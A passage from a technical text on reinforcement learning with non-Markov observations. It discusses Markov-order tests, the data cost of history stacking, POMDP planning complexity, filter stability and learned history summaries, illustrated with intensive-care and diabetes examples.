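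Mysore's explanation is that in tasks with few measurements, the forest is flexible enough to learn the pattern in the noise, leaving nothing for the linear models to find. This is plausible, but the expectation that more carry-over means a larger violation is also doubtful. Suppose the true measurement keeps 90% of its deviation from the average at each step, and that the measurement and the sensor error get equally large random changes. The best linear forecast then benefits from one older reading as follows:

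| Share of sensor error carried over | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the measurement and the error fade at the same rate, so their sum is itself first-order and even a perfect score would fall. Some of the eight apparent failures may therefore be correct answers that look wrong because the experiment was set up wrongly.

In 13 of the 16 combinations, programs that trained with 90% carry-over did significantly worse than those with none. But carry-over also makes the errors larger overall, so the damage doesn't come only from the Markov violation.

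A clearer test used CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. When Mysore hid the velocities, the score for a trained policy rose from 0 to 0.42. The policy that saw only the current positions averaged 43 points out of 500, while one that also saw the two previous observations got all 500. But when actions were random, the score with hidden velocities was only 0.002, although the same information was missing. A low score can therefore reflect the behaviour that produced the data, which the analyst can't change in hospital records.

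### What a hidden state does to these methods

The methods rest on different assumptions, and medical data can break most of them:

| Method | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | the first order it can't reject | actions depend only on the state; accurate predictors; the influence of the past fades |
| Ratio method | one estimated order | a finite order exists; fixed rules and stable averages; the influence of the past fades |
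| Lambda discrepancy | a difference in Q-values | converged estimates; a policy that uses only the state |
| Violation score | a number from 0 to 1 | two earlier steps are enough to reveal the violation, and their remaining effect is roughly linear |

With a hidden state, usually no finite order is correct, so the sequential test should reject every $k$ given enough data. Shi and colleagues tried the test on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a program listens for it, hearing the correct side 70% of the time. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected well over half the time for almost every $k$ up to 10. When they added the tiger's true location to the observations, the test rejected about as often as expected by chance.

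The test rejected less often as $k$ grew, because ten sounds already give a fairly good idea of where the tiger is and an eleventh adds little. With limited data, the procedure may stop at some $k$ because the remaining dependence is too weak to detect. The reported order would then rise if more patients joined the study. The order of four found for OhioT1DM could be an example.

The ratio method cannot report a hidden state because it assumes a finite order exists. If each extra step reduces the measured violation by 30%, the ratio is about 0.34 at every order, and the method selects the largest order it considers, unless estimation error or the constant $c$ dominates first. If each extra step reduces the violation by only 10%, the ratios are about 0.73, and the method detects no drop even though the dependence lasts much longer.

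The lambda discrepancy doesn't require the dependence to have a finite order, and an analyst can recompute it as the stack grows. With a hidden state it may never reach exactly zero, but it is in units of reward, so the analyst can judge whether the remaining difference matters for the decision. By contrast, the violation score covers only the two steps before the present, so with hourly data it could be zero for a drug whose effect starts ten hours after the dose.

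## What does it cost to put a longer history into the state?

If a process has order two or four, stacking that many steps gives the Bellman equation a valid state again. The price is a much larger table. For $k = 2$, with $o^-$ and $a^-$ for the previous observation and action, the equation is

$$q(o^-,a^-,o,a) = \sum_{o',\,r} \Pr(o', r \mid o^-,a^-,o,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(o,a,o',a')\,\bigr].$$

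The table has the same form as before, except that each entry is now indexed by two observations and two actions. With $O$ possible observations and $A$ actions, stacking $k$ steps gives $O^k A^{k-1}$ states and $(OA)^k$ state-action pairs.

The AI Clinician had 750 patient clusters and 25 treatments, and its training data covered roughly 13,700 stays of at most 18 four-hour blocks. The table compares the number of Q-values with the number of recorded examples. The number of examples falls slightly as $k$ grows, because the first blocks of a stay don't have enough earlier blocks to fill the history.

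| Steps in the state | State-action pairs | Recorded examples, at most | Examples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,750 | 246,000 | 13 |
| 2 | 352 million | 232,000 | 1 per 1,500 pairs |
| 3 | 6.6 trillion | 219,000 | 1 per 30 million pairs |

Keeping 13 examples per pair at $k = 2$ would take more than 250 million admissions.

Many of these pairs never occur, since patients in a given cluster move to only some of the others and doctors often repeat the last dose. But even if doctors chose among only five treatments in each cluster, and each choice could lead to only ten clusters, two steps would still give 187,500 pairs, with little more than one example for each on average.

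### Memory and computing time

At four bytes per Q-value, the table takes up 75 kilobytes for one step, 1.4 gigabytes for two and 26 terabytes for three. A program that learns from records can avoid most of this memory use by storing only the stacks that occur in them, at most 232,000 entries for $k = 2$.

With a two-step history, each round of value iteration takes about 264 billion operations, which an ordinary workstation can do in minutes. The earlier rule, actions times states squared, would give about 5 quadrillion. The actual number is lower because a stacked state has only 750 possible successors for each action, since everything in the next stack except the new observation is already fixed. A three-step history takes 18,750 times as long as a two-step one.

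### Too few patients per entry

Missing data are harder to work around. Suppose all 25 treatments have the same true survival rate of 80% in some state. With 13 patients on each treatment, there is a 76% chance that at least one treatment has a perfect record. With five patients on each, this is almost certain. The maximum in the Bellman equation then selects the lucky treatment and passes its inflated value back to earlier states. Including a longer history removes the error from leaving it out but adds this overestimate, which can easily be the larger error when the set of records is fixed.

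One way to fit a longer history into a table of the same size is to describe each step less precisely. A table of about 18,750 state-action pairs can hold two steps with 27 clusters and five treatments, or four steps with five clusters and two treatments. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the older steps add. In the diabetes data, most of the estimated improvement came from the first extra hour of history.

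A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each history. Its input grows only in proportion to $k$, from three numbers for one hour of the diabetes data to 15 for four hours. But its estimate of the value of a history that nobody in the records has had relies on similar histories having similar values, and there may be too few examples to check this.

### Fewer patients share a history

A longer state also makes it harder to evaluate a new policy from old records. In the earlier coin-flip example, with 20 decisions between two actions, half of the runs contributed at each decision when the state was a single step. With a stack of $k$ steps, a run contributes only if its last $k$ actions all agree with the target policy. This happens with probability $1/2^k$, and each contributing run gets a weight of $2^k$.

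Under the same assumptions as before, Kallus and Uehara's efficiency bound becomes:

| Steps in the state | Efficiency bound | Runs for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 78 | 7,800 |
| 3 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 542 | 54,200 |
| 10 | 12,286 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 210 million |

The first and last rows are the earlier results for a Markov state and for the full history. Going from one step to two roughly doubles the number of runs needed, which many studies could manage. If doctors instead spread their choices evenly over 25 treatments, every added step would multiply the weights by 25.

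### The combination lock

A program that can experiment can collect data beyond existing records, but it has to find out which sequences of actions are worth trying. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a combination lock to show how much experimentation this can take.

In a version of the lock with $k$ steps, the program chooses one of $A$ actions at each step and always observes the same thing. It gets a reward at the end only if all $k$ actions are correct. The last $k$ actions determine the reward, so the order is only $k$, but a failed attempt rules out just one of the $A^k$ sequences. With 25 actions and three steps, there are 15,625 sequences, and the program needs 7,813 attempts on average. With five steps, it needs almost 4.9 million.

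If the lock clicks after every correct action, the program can learn the combination one action at a time. It needs at most 25 attempts for each of the three actions, or 75 in total, instead of up to 15,625. In intensive care, blood pressure often gives similar feedback, because it shows within hours whether a treatment is working. A sequence of drugs whose benefit appears only months later is closer to the lock that doesn't click.

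Chance makes the search longer still. If the correct sequence only raises the probability of a reward from 50% to 60%, the program has to try each sequence many times to notice the difference. For an advantage of $\varepsilon$, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ attempts per sequence. Efroni and colleagues conclude that in the worst case any learning method needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

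runs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

### How many runs are enough?

Efroni and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of runs needed when the last $k$ observations and the actions between them always reveal the hidden state, as two sharp camera readings reveal the ball's velocity. They treat the stack as a single "megastate" and apply a standard learning algorithm for Markov decision processes. The algorithm needs on the order of $(OA)^k/\varepsilon^2$ runs, multiplied by a power of the run's length.

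The two bounds differ by a factor of $O^k$, which is 562,500 for 750 clusters and two steps. Efroni and colleagues conjectured that this factor is unnecessary. Later that year, *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) proved a bound that is polynomial in $A^k$, the number of observations, the number of hidden states and the length of the run. The number of observations no longer has $k$ in its exponent. The bound doesn't specify the power of $A^k$, so it could still be far above the lower bound.

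Their algorithm saves data by learning a model of the hidden process instead of a separate value for every history. With 10 hidden states, 25 actions and 750 observations, such a model has about 10,000 probabilities per time step, however long the relevant history is. The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, then follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. If the policy earns less than its model predicted, the new data rule out that model. The result bounds the number of runs needed but not the computing time, and searching through all plausible models can be very slow.

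When observations are as varied as camera images, even a number of runs proportional to the number of possible observations, $O$, is too large. Efroni and colleagues show that the number of runs an existing method for such problems needs doesn't depend on $O$ when $k = 1$, but can grow at least in proportion to $O$ when $k = 2$. With two steps in the state, actions also depend on the previous observation, so the hidden state is no longer the only link between past and future.

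They fix this by having the program follow its current policy for part of the run and then choose $k$ actions at random. Their bound includes the factor $A^k$ because random choices match any particular sequence of $k$ actions with probability $1/A^k$. The number of observations doesn't appear directly in the bound, but the program needs a suitable family of candidate Q-functions. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) points out that a family containing every possible function of the stack can bring back the factor $O^k$.

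Problems other than locks can also require exponentially many runs. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) finds that when it takes $k$ *future* observations to tell hidden states apart, the number of runs needed grows at least as fast as $A^{k-1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Liu and colleagues show that prior knowledge can help. If a short list of action sequences is known to distinguish the hidden states, the length of the list replaces the exponential factor. With ten established test protocols, that factor would be 10 instead of 15,625, the number of possible sequences of three treatments.

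### Delayed actions

A delay of $d$ steps raises the order to $d + 1$. If the process is otherwise first-order, though, the usual repair from the first chapter needs only the last observation and the $d$ pending actions, not a full stack of $d + 1$ steps. This gives $O A^d$ states and $O A^{d+1}$ state-action pairs. For the 750 clusters and 25 treatments:

| Delay | Pairs with pending actions only | Pairs with full stack |
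|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 468,750 | 352 million |
| 2 steps | 11.7 million | 6.6 trillion |
| 3 steps | 293 million | 124 quadrillion |

Leaving out the older observations cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 750 per step of delay, but that number still grows by a factor of 25 with each step.

The exponent depends on both the delay and how often the program acts. Liotet discusses the argument that game-playing programs have an unfair advantage over people unless they have a similar reaction time, which averages about 250 milliseconds in some groups. At 60 frames a second, that is 15 frames. A program that chooses between two buttons in every frame has 32,768 possible lists of pending actions for each screen. If it chooses once every four frames, about four actions are pending and there are 16 possible lists.

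A delay does some damage even if the program remembers everything relevant. Liotet proves that the best achievable return falls as the delay grows. A program with a short delay can imitate one with a longer delay by waiting before it sends each command, but not the reverse. The thesis also covers actions that affect several later steps, such as doses of warfarin, and shows that adding past actions to the state restores a Markov decision process in that case too.

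### Planning when part of the state is hidden

The difficulties so far come mainly from having to learn how the process works. When the state is hidden, choosing the best actions can be intractable even for a program that is given every probability.

In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a hidden-state process is *PSPACE-hard*. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include all of NP, the class behind the hardness result for memoryless policies. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) lists several related results. Getting within a fixed distance of the best value is also PSPACE-hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some of the best policies are too long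 to write down in a reasonable amount of space. When the process runs forever and later rewards are discounted, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value.

These are worst cases. Golowich and colleagues noticed that in one of the original constructions the program gets no observations about the hidden state, so they asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative.

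Suppose a patient is either stable or deteriorating, and each hour there is a 50% chance that a laboratory result shows which. One doctor is certain that the patient is stable, and another is certain that the patient is deteriorating. They expect different results, but they agree on the 50% chance of getting no result, so their predictions of what they will see in the next hour are only half as far apart as their beliefs about the patient.

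Golowich and colleagues call a process *observable* with constant $\omega$ if this ratio never falls below $\omega$. For any two sets of probabilities $b$ and $b'$ over the hidden states, and the resulting probabilities $Kb$ and $Kb'$ of the next reading,

$$\lVert Kb - Kb' \rVert_1 \ge \omega\,\lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The example has $\omega = 1/2$. The condition doesn't restrict how the patient's condition changes or how treatments affect it, which is an advantage because a hospital can order more tests but can't change physiology. It does require at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

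Under this condition, a policy that uses only a fairly short window of observations and actions is nearly optimal, and an algorithm can find one in *quasipolynomial* time. For a problem of size $n$, that is roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which grows much more slowly than $2^n$. At $n = 1{,}000$, with logarithms to base 2, $n^{\log n}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Even $10^{30}$ steps is far too many to run, so the result mainly helps explain what makes planning hard and does not give hospitals a practical method.

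Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do substantially better, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that hypothesis, as does an algorithm that OpenAI announced the day before Anthropic's paper appeared. A much faster planning method for observable processes is therefore no longer ruled out, though nobody has found one by this route. The new algorithms don't make such problems easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility for any input that fits in a computer's memory. The PSPACE-hardness result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

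*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. There must be a rule for guessing the hidden state from a single observation that is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. In the laboratory example, one can read off the state when a result arrives and flip a coin otherwise, so $\rho = 0.75$.

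Over a long enough window, the rule is almost sure to be right at least once. If the program knew when, it could forget everything before that moment. Because it doesn't, it keeps the recent window together with a list of probabilities for how long ago the last correct guess was. For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and an allowed loss of $\varepsilon$, the window has length

$$\frac{2}{\rho}\,\log\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

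For 72 hourly steps and a loss of 0.1, this gives 33 hours. Even with only two treatments, the algorithm's bound then allows for more than $10^{35}$ windows. The method also needs the list of probabilities, because it holds whatever still matters from before the window.

### How quickly old information fades

Whether a window is enough by itself depends on *filter stability*. A *filter* is the rule that updates the probabilities of the hidden states after each action and observation. It is stable if the effect of its starting probabilities gradually fades, so that two people with different initial beliefs come to agree after seeing the same observations.

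Suppose the patient in the laboratory example has a 10% chance of switching between stable and deteriorating each hour, whatever the treatment. The two doctors, who disagree completely at first, will agree from the moment they see a result onward, because it replaces their old beliefs. Until then, the gap between their probabilities shrinks by 20% an hour, because random changes in the patient's condition make those beliefs less relevant.

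Golowich and colleagues prove that with $S$ hidden states, the expected difference between an arbitrary belief and one that starts from equal probabilities is at most

$$S\,(1-\omega^4)^t$$

after $t$ steps. For the laboratory example, it takes 83 hours for this limit to fall below 0.01. The true forgetting is much faster. If one belief uses the entire history and the other starts from equal probabilities and uses only the last $k$ readings, the average difference is $0.83 \times 0.4^k$, which is below 0.01 after five hours. The general limit has to cover far less favourable processes with the same $\omega$.

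How much does the remaining disagreement matter for decisions? Kara and Yüksel had shown that a policy with a short memory can be nearly optimal if the hidden state mixes well under every action. Kara gives error bounds in terms of filter stability itself. Let $L_t$ be the largest average difference, over possible policies, between the belief from the full history and the belief from the window alone. If no reward is larger than $R$ in size, the policy that Q-learning finds with the window as its state loses at most

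$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t \;+\; \frac{\gamma R\,\alpha\, w}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

on average, compared with the best policy that uses the full history.

The second term applies when the program sorts continuous measurements into bins. It depends on the width $w$ of the widest bin and on $\alpha$, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the measurements vary. Narrower bins reduce this term but multiply the number of windows, as longer windows also do, so a fixed amount of data limits how far the program can do both. Because $L_t$ is an average, a rare history in which the filter forgets slowly has little effect on this bound, unlike on the earlier bound by Chandak and colleagues.

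To see how the bound compares with the real loss, suppose the doctor gets one point an hour for treating a deteriorating patient or leaving a stable one untreated, and learns the score only after the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to act on the latest result, however old it is, and after a long run its value is 9.17. A policy with a window of $k$ readings acts on the latest result in the window, or guesses if there is none. Since treatments don't affect the patient here, the window can leave them out, so there are $3^k$ possible windows, with two actions for each.

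| Readings in the window | Q-values | True loss | Kara's limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.67 | 67 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.67 | 27 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.27 | 11 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.11 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 1,458 | 0.017 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 13,122 | 0.0027 | 0.11 |

Each additional reading cuts both the true loss and the limit by 60% and triples the size of the table. The limit is 40 times the true loss in every row. With three or fewer readings, it is above 10, the highest possible total score, so it guarantees nothing. Much of the gap arises because the limit allows for wrong decisions that affect the whole future, whereas here a wrong decision loses at most one point. An analyst who relied on the limit to keep the loss below 1 would choose six readings, although two are enough.

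When a program evaluates a policy with a linear formula instead of a table, Kara's limit also includes the error of the best linear fit times a multiplier. The multiplier grows with the number of features and becomes very large if some features are nearly redundant. Readings from successive hours are often similar, so a longer window can easily add nearly redundant features.

Some processes forget too slowly for a short window to be enough. Dobson and colleagues construct one in which the time to forget grows in proportion to the number of hidden states, even though its observations are informative by a measure similar to $\omega$. In the T-maze, the colour of the cue is visible only at the start, so a window that stops one step short of the cue is no better at the junction than the latest observation alone. As the window gets longer, the table grows exponentially, but the loss stays constant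 until the window reaches the cue, and then drops to zero.

The laboratory example can also be solved with a much smaller state than a long window. If the state contains only the current reading and the previous treatment, the program can act on each new result and repeat the previous treatment when there isn't one. The previous treatment then reflects the last result, so 12 Q-values are enough to match the policy that uses the full history. Q-learning wouldn't find this policy from records of random treatments, though, because in those records the previous treatment is unrelated to any earlier result.

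## Can a short summary replace a long history?

In the laboratory example, a window of eight readings needs a table of 13,122 Q-values. A program that stores only the last result, however old, needs four, one for each combination of result and treatment. It even earns slightly more, because a window of eight hours occasionally contains no result at all. The last result is a *summary* of the history: a quantity that the program updates at each step from its old value and whatever has just happened,

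$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Here the rule $f$ replaces the stored result when a new one arrives and otherwise leaves it alone.

### What a summary has to preserve

The proof that the state equation gives the right Q-values relied on the Markov assumption in one line, where it replaced probabilities given the history with probabilities given the state. A summary is therefore enough if, for every history and action, it predicts the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does:

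$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The summary doesn't have to predict anything else. If the ward's temperature affects neither the patient nor the reward, the summary can leave it out.

Neither condition is enough alone. A summary that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly, but it usually doesn't predict the reward. If the reward depended only on the ball's current position on the track, that position would predict the reward exactly, but not the next position.

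Chandak and colleagues require the summary to predict the next *observation* as well as the full history does, which is a stronger condition. Because the program has the rule $f$, it can then predict the summary's next value equally well. In their setting it can also predict the reward equally well, because the reward depends only on the summary, the action and the next observation. The stronger condition is convenient for training because the records contain the observations to be predicted. Chandak and colleagues train one network to compress the past into a few numbers and a second to predict the next observation from them, then run deep Q-learning on those numbers.

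The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a summary to lead to the best actions. The last laboratory result doesn't meet them, because the expected reward also depends on the result's age. Acting on the result is right with probability 1 when it is fresh, 0.9 after an hour and 0.82 after two hours. Adding the age to the summary would satisfy both conditions but never change the best treatment. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, define a valid state as one that is Markov and leads to the same best actions as the full window.

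The main kinds of summary differ in what they keep and in how their cost grows with a longer history:

| Summary | What the program keeps | When it works | Cost of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lags | the last $k$ steps, with a small table for each | past steps don't interact | one more small table, but many more states |
| Variable-length memory | a recent stretch, longer after some events | the relevant past is close, or the steps between vary little | extra states only where they help |
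| Selected lags | certain measurements from certain steps | nothing important is hidden | a few more entries |
| Fading average | one running average per possible observation | exact order and timing matter little | none |
| Recurrent network | a fixed list of numbers | training finds a good update rule | harder training |
| Transformer | every step | the history fits in memory | total work grows with the square of the length |

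### Separate contributions from each lag

Suppose a measurement has 10 possible values and its next value depends on the last three. A full table has a row for each of the 1,000 recent histories, with nine free probabilities per row, or 9,000 numbers. A *mixture transition model* instead gives each lag (the number of steps back) a small table of its own and takes a weighted average:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, o_{t-2}) = \lambda_1 P_1(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) + \lambda_2 P_2(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) + \lambda_3 P_3(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-2}).$$

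Each of the three small tables has 90 free probabilities. The three weights add up to one, so only two are free, which brings the total to 272 parameters. If all lags share one table, the total is 92. A fourth lag would add 91 parameters to the version with separate tables but make the full table ten times as large. Liotet notes that different parameter values can produce the same probabilities, so 272 is more than the model needs. Without this redundancy, 252 parameters remain.

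Liotet applies the same idea to actions whose effects spread over several steps. At each step, the process responds to one of the recent actions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The average delay is a poor guide to how much reward is lost. In one example, a process jumps at random between two states, and an action earns 1 if it suits the state in which it takes effect. If actions take effect immediately 40% of the time and two steps later 60%, the average delay is 1.2 steps and the best policy earns 0.7 per step. With a constant delay of one step, no policy can earn more than 0.5.

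In a different version, each lag contributes an old state together with the action taken in it. Liotet proves that if the frequencies of states and actions converge, a policy designed for the ordinary first-order process, which looks only at the current state, earns the same long-run average reward in both processes. Over a long run, every state-action pair occupies each lag in turn, so the weights don't affect the average.

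In the version with spread-out actions, though, the mixture reduces only what a program has to learn about the process. The program still needs the list of recent actions to have a Markov state, so the number of states grows as quickly as with a constant delay.

The larger weakness is that the contributions are separate, so the effect of one action can't depend on another. In treat-or-wait, suppose the doctors treat at random in 20% of hours, and an analyst fits the reward as one number for the current action plus another for the previous one. The best fit assigns treatment a benefit now and a larger penalty in the next hour, so treatment looks worse than waiting, whatever happened before. The program has the previous action as an input but can't represent the rule "treat only after a wait", so it never treats and earns 0 instead of 5.26. The model would fail on the lamp with two buttons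 for the same reason.

### Looking further back only where it helps

Suppose a drug becomes toxic when a patient gets it three hours in a row. A three-hour window has eight possible treatment histories, but it's enough to know how many hours in a row the patient has just been treated, which is zero, one, two, or at least three. If toxicity took ten hours in a row, this count would have 11 possible values, compared with 1,024 possible histories.

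A *suffix tree* is a set of recent sequences of different lengths, chosen so that every sufficiently long history ends in exactly one of them. For the program to update its state without rereading the history, the current sequence and the new observation must also determine the next sequence. This can require extra sequences. For example, if the meaning of a treatment after a wait depends on what came before the wait, the program has to distinguish waits by what preceded them, even if the difference doesn't matter yet.

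Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, study how to choose a summary from data. They want one that behaves like a Markov process for the purpose of prediction, has few states and models the observations well. Their criterion adds a penalty for the number of states to a measure of how badly the model fits:

$$\text{cost} = -\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{model}) + \text{penalty}.$$

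A common penalty is half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each free probability. With 1,000 observations and two possible outcomes, splitting one case into two adds about 3.5 to the penalty. Suppose the split separates cases with a 60% chance of some outcome from cases with a 40% chance. With 100 examples of each, the log-likelihood improves by 4.0, so the split is worthwhile. With 50 of each, it improves by only 2.0, so the program keeps the shorter memory.

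Hutter and Sunehag prove that, given enough data, this criterion selects only summaries that predict as well as any candidate. The theorem requires a finite set of candidates, long-run frequencies that converge, and a penalty that grows more slowly than the amount of data. The proof covers predicting a sequence, and they discuss choosing actions only briefly.

A suffix tree must branch on recent steps before it can branch on older ones. If the T-maze had a corridor of ten cells, each with walls randomly coloured black or white, the tree would need 1,024 branches for each colour of the cue, even though the wall colours are irrelevant. No finite tree is exact for the Even Process, where predictions depend on whether the current run of 1s has an odd or even length so far. A summary with two values is enough for that process if it switches value after each 1 and resets after a 0.

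### Selecting individual measurements

If some old measurements matter but the ones around them don't, a program can pick them out individually. Xu and colleagues start from a *causal graph*, a diagram of which measurements directly influence which later ones. Their procedure works backwards from the last reward. At each step it keeps the direct causes of the reward and any older measurements that the next state will need. If the next state needs a measurement that hasn't been taken yet, the procedure keeps that measurement's causes instead.

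Suppose a patient has ten measurements each hour, and the next glucose level depends on the current one and on the carbohydrates eaten five hours ago. A window that reaches back to that meal covers six hours, so it has 60 entries. The procedure keeps only seven of them: the current glucose level and the six hourly carbohydrate entries. Only the oldest carbohydrate entry affects the next glucose level, but the other five are needed because each will become the oldest in a later hour.

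Xu and colleagues proved that this state is minimal: if any entry were left out, it would no longer work for some process with the same graph. They then tested it on simulated processes with ten measurements per step and dependence reaching back five or ten steps. Although the minimal state is sufficient for the best policy, a neural network using it did worse than networks with ordinary windows in three of the four settings. They suggest that the network adapted too closely to its earliest data, and that redundant measurements make it easier for a network to adjust later.

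An alternative, multi-order state exposure (MOSE), starts with the full window. As it learns the Q-values, it also learns which entries to switch off. In the main simulations, MOSE did better than both the windows and the minimal state throughout 500,000 training episodes. A version that could never switch off the minimal state's entries did better still. The gaps were small in a harder, nonlinear simulation.

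As training went on, MOSE switched off more of the irrelevant entries, but it also made the worrying error of switching off more of those in the minimal state. Some of these may have been replaceable, since two measurements can carry the same information, but Xu and colleagues attribute at least part of the problem to limited data. The version that protects the minimal state requires the correct causal graph, with no hidden common causes. The basic construction also assumes that an action directly affects only the next step, so the analyst would have to extend it to handle many of the drugs in the earlier chapters.

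### Fading averages

A fading average needs no list of lags. In 2025 Eberhard and co-authors proposed *memory traces*, which update a running average of the observations:

$$m_t = \lambda\, m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, o_t.$$

Each observation is coded as a list with a 1 for the value that occurred and 0s for the others, so the trace has one entry per possible observation, no matter how long the history is. The effective dose applies the same idea to doses of a drug.

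Unlike a window that is too short, a trace in the T-maze never loses the cue entirely. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a red cue from 20 steps ago still contributes 0.012 to the entry for red, while the entry for blue is zero, so the program only has to check which entry is larger. But after 100 steps, the contribution is less than 0.000003, and any noise would hide it. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 increases it to 0.004, but makes recent observations harder to tell apart.

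Different histories can also produce the same trace. When $\lambda$ is about 0.618, one event in the latest step adds exactly as much as two earlier events, one a step before and the other two steps before. A program with this trace can't distinguish a patient who has just had a dose from one who had two doses in the hours before.

The Even Process causes a different problem. During a run of ones, the trace approaches its upper limit, and the program would have to determine from it whether the number of steps so far is odd or even. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the traces after 40 and 41 ones differ by less than 0.002, yet the correct predictions are different. The trace contains the necessary information, but in a form that is very hard to use.

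### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network learns its own update rule instead of using a fixed averaging rule. If training finds a suitable rule, the network can store a cue unchanged for a hundred steps or flip a number at every step. The most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has adjustable gates that control what it keeps, adds and erases.

*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* tests how well networks do this as the task demands more memory. In one set of tasks, the next observation is the fractional part of the sum of the last $k$ observations, and the program earns a point for guessing which of eight equal intervals it will fall in. To update the sum, the program has to know which observation to drop at each step, so it needs all $k$ of them. The experiments varied $k$ from 0 to 7, with a million training steps and ten random seeds for each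 setting. Performance fell as $k$ rose for every type of memory, with both deep Q-learning and PPO, a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly. A simple recurrent network did as well as an LSTM or slightly better, but the LSTM was clearly better when the task used squares of the observations.

In another set, a short summary exists but is hard to learn. Each observation mixes the current hidden state with the previous one,

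$$o_t = z_t + w\, z_{t-1},$$

and the reward depends on identifying $z_t$. The observations have infinite order when $w$ is between 0 and 1, but a program that remembers the last hidden state can compute the new one as $o_t - w z_{t-1}$, so a single number is enough. Performance still fell steadily as $w$ rose towards 1. A likely reason is that mistakes last longer. With $w = 0.5$, an error in the remembered number halves at each step, but with $w = 0.94$ it shrinks by only 6%.

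Extra memory doesn't help with every kind of delay. When the experiments delayed the rewards but left the observations complete, the best policy needed only the current observation, and networks with memory did no better than a network without it. A network also can't recover information it never receives. In the sepsis study, a recurrent summary of measurements didn't make up for the doses missing from its input.

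Atari-playing programs have moved from stacked screens to learned memory. R2D2, for example, combines deep Q-learning with an LSTM. Xu and colleagues tested whether the LSTM's current memory was enough by adding MOSE, which also selects entries from the LSTM's earlier memories. With MOSE, the average score after two million training steps rose from 5,557 to 7,483 in Krull and from 12,435 to 15,640 in BattleZone. The Krull result is more convincing, because the reported spread of MOSE's BattleZone scores was 5,410, larger than the gain. It fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the LSTM sometimes forgets things that still matter, although two games are little evidence.

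A *transformer* avoids this kind of forgetting by keeping every step in its input. At each step it computes a weighted average over the whole history, with weights that depend on the content, so it can give an old cue as much weight as the latest observation. Liotet uses a transformer for delayed observations. It takes the last observed state and the actions since then, and produces a summary of the probabilities for each state the program hasn't observed yet. Learning from these summaries was faster and gave better results than learning from the raw list of actions, especially in highly random processes. However, a transformer compares each new step with all the earlier ones, so ten times as many steps require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

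### Training the summary for reward

A summary trained to predict observations may store details that never affect a decision, such as the age of the last laboratory result. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the summary and the policy together for reward instead. Their program has a small number of memory values. At each step it draws a new memory value with probability $\nu(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ and then an action with probability $\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$. After a run, it adjusts both sets of probabilities in the direction

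$$\sum_t G_t\,\bigl[\,\nabla \log \nu(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) + \nabla \log \phi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigr],$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards and each $\nabla \log$ term is the change that would make that choice more likely. The method thus treats writing to memory as another kind of action, and reinforces it when good results follow. It doesn't use the Bellman equation, so the summary doesn't have to be Markov.

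Kar and colleagues compared this method with two that train the summary to predict rewards and observations. They used five tasks: two mazes with identical-looking places, machine repair, CartPole with only the velocities visible, and the simulated treatment of a patient. In the treatment task, the program is given only the patient's current health and chooses between no treatment, a mild one and an aggressive one. Treatment adds to a hidden toxicity, and aggressive treatment also makes the patient resistant to later treatment. Recovery earns 50 points and failure loses 50. The program had three memory values for this task and between four and eight for the others.

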